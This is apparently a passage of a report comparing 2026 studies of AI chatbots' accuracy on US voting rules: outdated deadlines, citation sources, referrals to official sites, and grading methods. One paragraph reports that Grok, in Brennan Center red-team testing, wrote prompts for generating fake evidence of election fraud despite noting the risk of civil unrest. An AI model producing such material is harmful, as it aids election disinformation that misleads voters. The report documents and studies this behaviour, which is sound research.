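The researchers first wrote a full answer to every ordinary question from official sources. They graded a chatbot's answer as accurate only if it was current and complete. They graded it as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. The other grades were for outdated answers, false answers and refusals. A language model flagged possible problems, and seven analysts then graded the answers by hand.

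Grok 4.3 gave accurate and complete answers to 66 per cent of the ordinary English questions, compared with 89 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 84 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61 and 64 per cent. Every model did worse in Spanish, where Grok's score fell by ten points.

Across the six models, 16 per cent of the English answers were incomplete and 12 per cent were outdated or false. Every model, including Grok, made some errors of each kind, so Grok's error rate does not mean that a third of its answers were false.

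In at least one language, every model, including Grok, gave the outdated answer that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot solely because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. A court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Every model except Gemini also said that Arizona voters whose signatures did not match their records had five business days after the election to fix the problem. In 2026 they had five calendar days, so the deadline for the November midterms was Sunday the 8th, not Tuesday the 10th.

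The Arizona error was more dangerous than the one in July 2024, which concerned a deadline for parties, because an Arizona voter who trusted the later date could lose their vote. Simon had worried about this kind of error in 2024.

Seven of the 12 chatbot answers about the documents needed for an absentee ballot in Minnesota, Simon's state, were outdated or false. Many said the witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although any adult US citizen has been able to serve as a witness since 2024. Of the ten states, Minnesota also had the widest gap in accuracy between English answers (77 per cent) and Spanish answers (50 per cent).

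### Grok's sources and its handling of rumours

No model, including Grok, cited a post on X. In July 2024, Grok had cited one by the pundit Evan Kilgore. For ordinary questions, more than half of Grok's citations were to government sources and 0.2 per cent were to social media.

De la Fuente and colleagues tested Grok through OpenRouter, a service that lets software query many companies' models directly, rather than inside X. They warn that models reached this way may lack the instructions and election safeguards that companies add to their apps. The apparent great improvement may therefore not extend to Grok on X, which may still draw on popular posts but may also be more careful about elections than the version they tested.

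Models that cited more government sites were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but government sites made up 95 per cent of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38 per cent of Gemini's. Citing no sources was a much worse sign than citing few government sites, since only a third of the answers without citations were complete.

Grok did best on the leading questions. It rejected the false claims every time, and it was the only model to do so on a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting and returning other people's ballots) in North Carolina. It directed users to reliable sources in more than 90 per cent of these answers, in both languages. A language model graded this part of the study, and analysts checked only 5 per cent of its grades.

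Most of these rumours were old, and journalists had already debunked many of them. In 2024, Grok gave its list of nine states within hours of the news behind it. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to new or local claims, so Grok's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle another surprise like Biden's withdrawal.

The researchers also asked each question only once, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time. The two-point gap between Grok and Sonnet means very little, but the 23-point gap between Grok and GPT-5.5 is too large to put down to chance. Because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, chatbots would probably do better across the whole country.

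### Whether chatbots refer voters to official sites

The States United Democracy Center, a non-profit that supports state election officials, measured referrals more directly in *AI and Elections* (2026). It tested ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results, but not Grok. It found factual errors in 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's in autumn 2025, and none in January and February 2026.

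The drop to zero is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the two rounds used different questions. The researchers asked three kinds of question about six states in the first round, and a broader set about three states in the second. At least 79 of the 402 second-round answers were also bare lists of links, which contain no statement that could be wrong. ChatGPT probably improved, though, since its second-round answers contained text and covered harder questions.

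ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in only 39.4 per cent of its answers. It did so in 88.2 per cent of answers about the nearest polling place, which it could not work out without an address, but in 33.6 per cent of its other answers. The secretaries had wanted a referral with every answer about US elections.

Google's summaries mentioned a state site 55.6 per cent of the time. Around 2 February, Google began replacing many of them with lists of links, and States United put the rate for those lists at zero. That figure exaggerates the change, because the lists still contained between one and two links to state government sites on average, but they had no text telling users which link to trust.

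The questions closest to Grok's 2024 error were about who was running for office. ChatGPT left out candidates in 88.9 per cent of its answers about races for governor, mostly because Arizona's field was large and still changing. Almost none of the answers about candidates linked to a state election site, so someone who asked either chatbot whether a candidate could still get on the ballot would probably not have been referred to one.

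States United recommended that companies put a referral in a banner outside the chatbot's answer. Anthropic does this when it directs Claude's users to TurboVote, a voting-information service run by Democracy Works. A banner has the advantage of not depending on what the model writes, as did X's Vote.gov message of August 2024.

It is unclear whether that message still appears, and no published test from 2026 seems to have checked. ISD's researchers bypassed the app where users would see it. They counted only the referrals that Grok wrote into its own answers, and only for the leading questions. The message's original wording mentioned the "2024 U.S. Elections", so X would have had to rewrite it for the midterms.

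Other companies have tried to improve the answers as well as the referrals. Luis Lozada, chief executive of Democracy Works, described in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) a service that gives AI companies election data from the jurisdictions responsible for it. This service could help with rules that have changed recently, like Arizona's. ISD's researchers, who tested the models in June, note that their results may not fully reflect Democracy Works' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

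### News, conspiracy theories and a larger test

Grok did worse in a test by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots. The company asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of all the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, compared with nearly 52 per cent of Grok's, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The test also found that 90 per cent of election answers failed in some way, but that figure includes political bias and poor sources as well as factual errors.

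Few of Forum AI's published examples concern how to vote. One example is whether voter ID laws protect or threaten democracy, a question on which Grok took the right-wing position however the testers phrased it. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* explains that AI judges graded the answers, after the company had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 per cent of the time. The judges could still have made many mistakes, though probably not enough to account for Grok's score.

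The Brennan Center, which had supported the secretaries' request in 2024, tested whether chatbots would endorse conspiracy theories about elections. Its researchers posed as sympathetic users and kept pressing. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that every chatbot disputed every theory. However, a third of the answers contained a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations.

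Many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. Norden also worried about what chatbots would do if formerly trusted agencies began publishing bad information. That is another reason to refer voters to state-run sites.

Grok can reject a false claim when a user asks about it, then help the same user spread it. In another part of the study, the researchers asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for generating fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok wrote the prompts, even though it noted that some of the material could lead to civil unrest. At first, it explained that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. In later runs, it omitted this explanation but still wrote the prompts.

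Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit, commissioned the largest test, which covered more than 150,000 answers from seven AI products but did not include Grok. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 per cent of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, skip a step or go on the wrong day. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

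### Why the error rates differ

| Test | Questions | Main result | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | How to vote in ten states | 29% of English answers incomplete, outdated or false | 34% |
| States United, January and February 2026 | Voting and candidates, mostly in three states | No factual errors | Not tested |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | News, including elections | Error in nearly 36% of election answers | Nearly 52% |
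| Brennan Center, published August 2026 | Conspiracy theories | Factual error in one answer in three | Wrote prompts for fake evidence |
| Gardner, October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% of answers wrong or outdated | Not tested |

Much of the difference comes from what the testers counted as an error. ISD's error rate for English answers is 29 per cent if incomplete answers count, 12 per cent if they don't, and 6 per cent if outdated answers are also excluded. States United did not count a missing candidate as a factual error. Forum AI counted any false statement, so a long answer could fail because of one wrong number that had little to do with the question.

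The questions also differed in difficulty. The date of a general election is easy to find, whereas the rules for an Ohio voter who has missed the address-change deadline depend on several conditions. *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, a column about Forum AI's results, reports a higher error rate for breaking news (44 per cent) than for questions that do not depend on recent events (26 per cent).

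Even small changes in a question can affect the answer. Utah asks people voting by mail for four digits of an ID number, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When ISD's researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check, compared with only 4 of 36 when they asked more general questions about voting by mail.

Chatbots' answers may also depend on who is asking. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying this, but Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that they said it was too early for firm conclusions. ISD's researchers could not measure the effect because they used no accounts or chat histories.

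The test results for individual chatbots are more consistent than the headline figures suggest. ChatGPT's error rate was about 9 per cent across all of Forum AI's topics and one in ten on Gardner's voting questions, and its model fell short on 11 per cent of ISD's questions. Claude's corresponding figures were 41 per cent, one in three and 36 per cent. Grok had errors in 43 per cent of its answers across Forum AI's topics and fell short on 34 per cent of ISD's questions. These percentages measure different things, but ChatGPT's figure is by far the lowest of these in each test. An average for chatbots therefore depends heavily on which ones the testers include.

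### What election officials said

Simon's advice had changed little since 2024. "The most trusted source are people who administer elections," he said in ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (July 2026). David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, also told voters to rely on officials, but thought AI might eventually help those officials get information out quickly.

Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, raised a problem that most of the tests would have missed. A voter who asks a chatbot about Harrison County without naming the state could get an answer for the wrong state, because seven other states have a Harrison County. ISD and States United named the state in nearly all their questions, which real voters may not do.

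Besides warning people, election officials can help chatbots give correct answers. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that researchers at a meeting days before the midterms called for closer coordination between election offices and AI companies. ISD's researchers recommended that officials remove outdated pages from their websites and regularly test chatbots with common voter questions. These steps would probably help most in places like Arizona, where even GPT-5.5 scored only 70 per cent and the researchers suspected that current information was hard to find. They would help less in Ohio, where scores ranged from 30 to 83 per cent. The best models evidently found the right information there, so the companies behind the others have more to fix than the state does.
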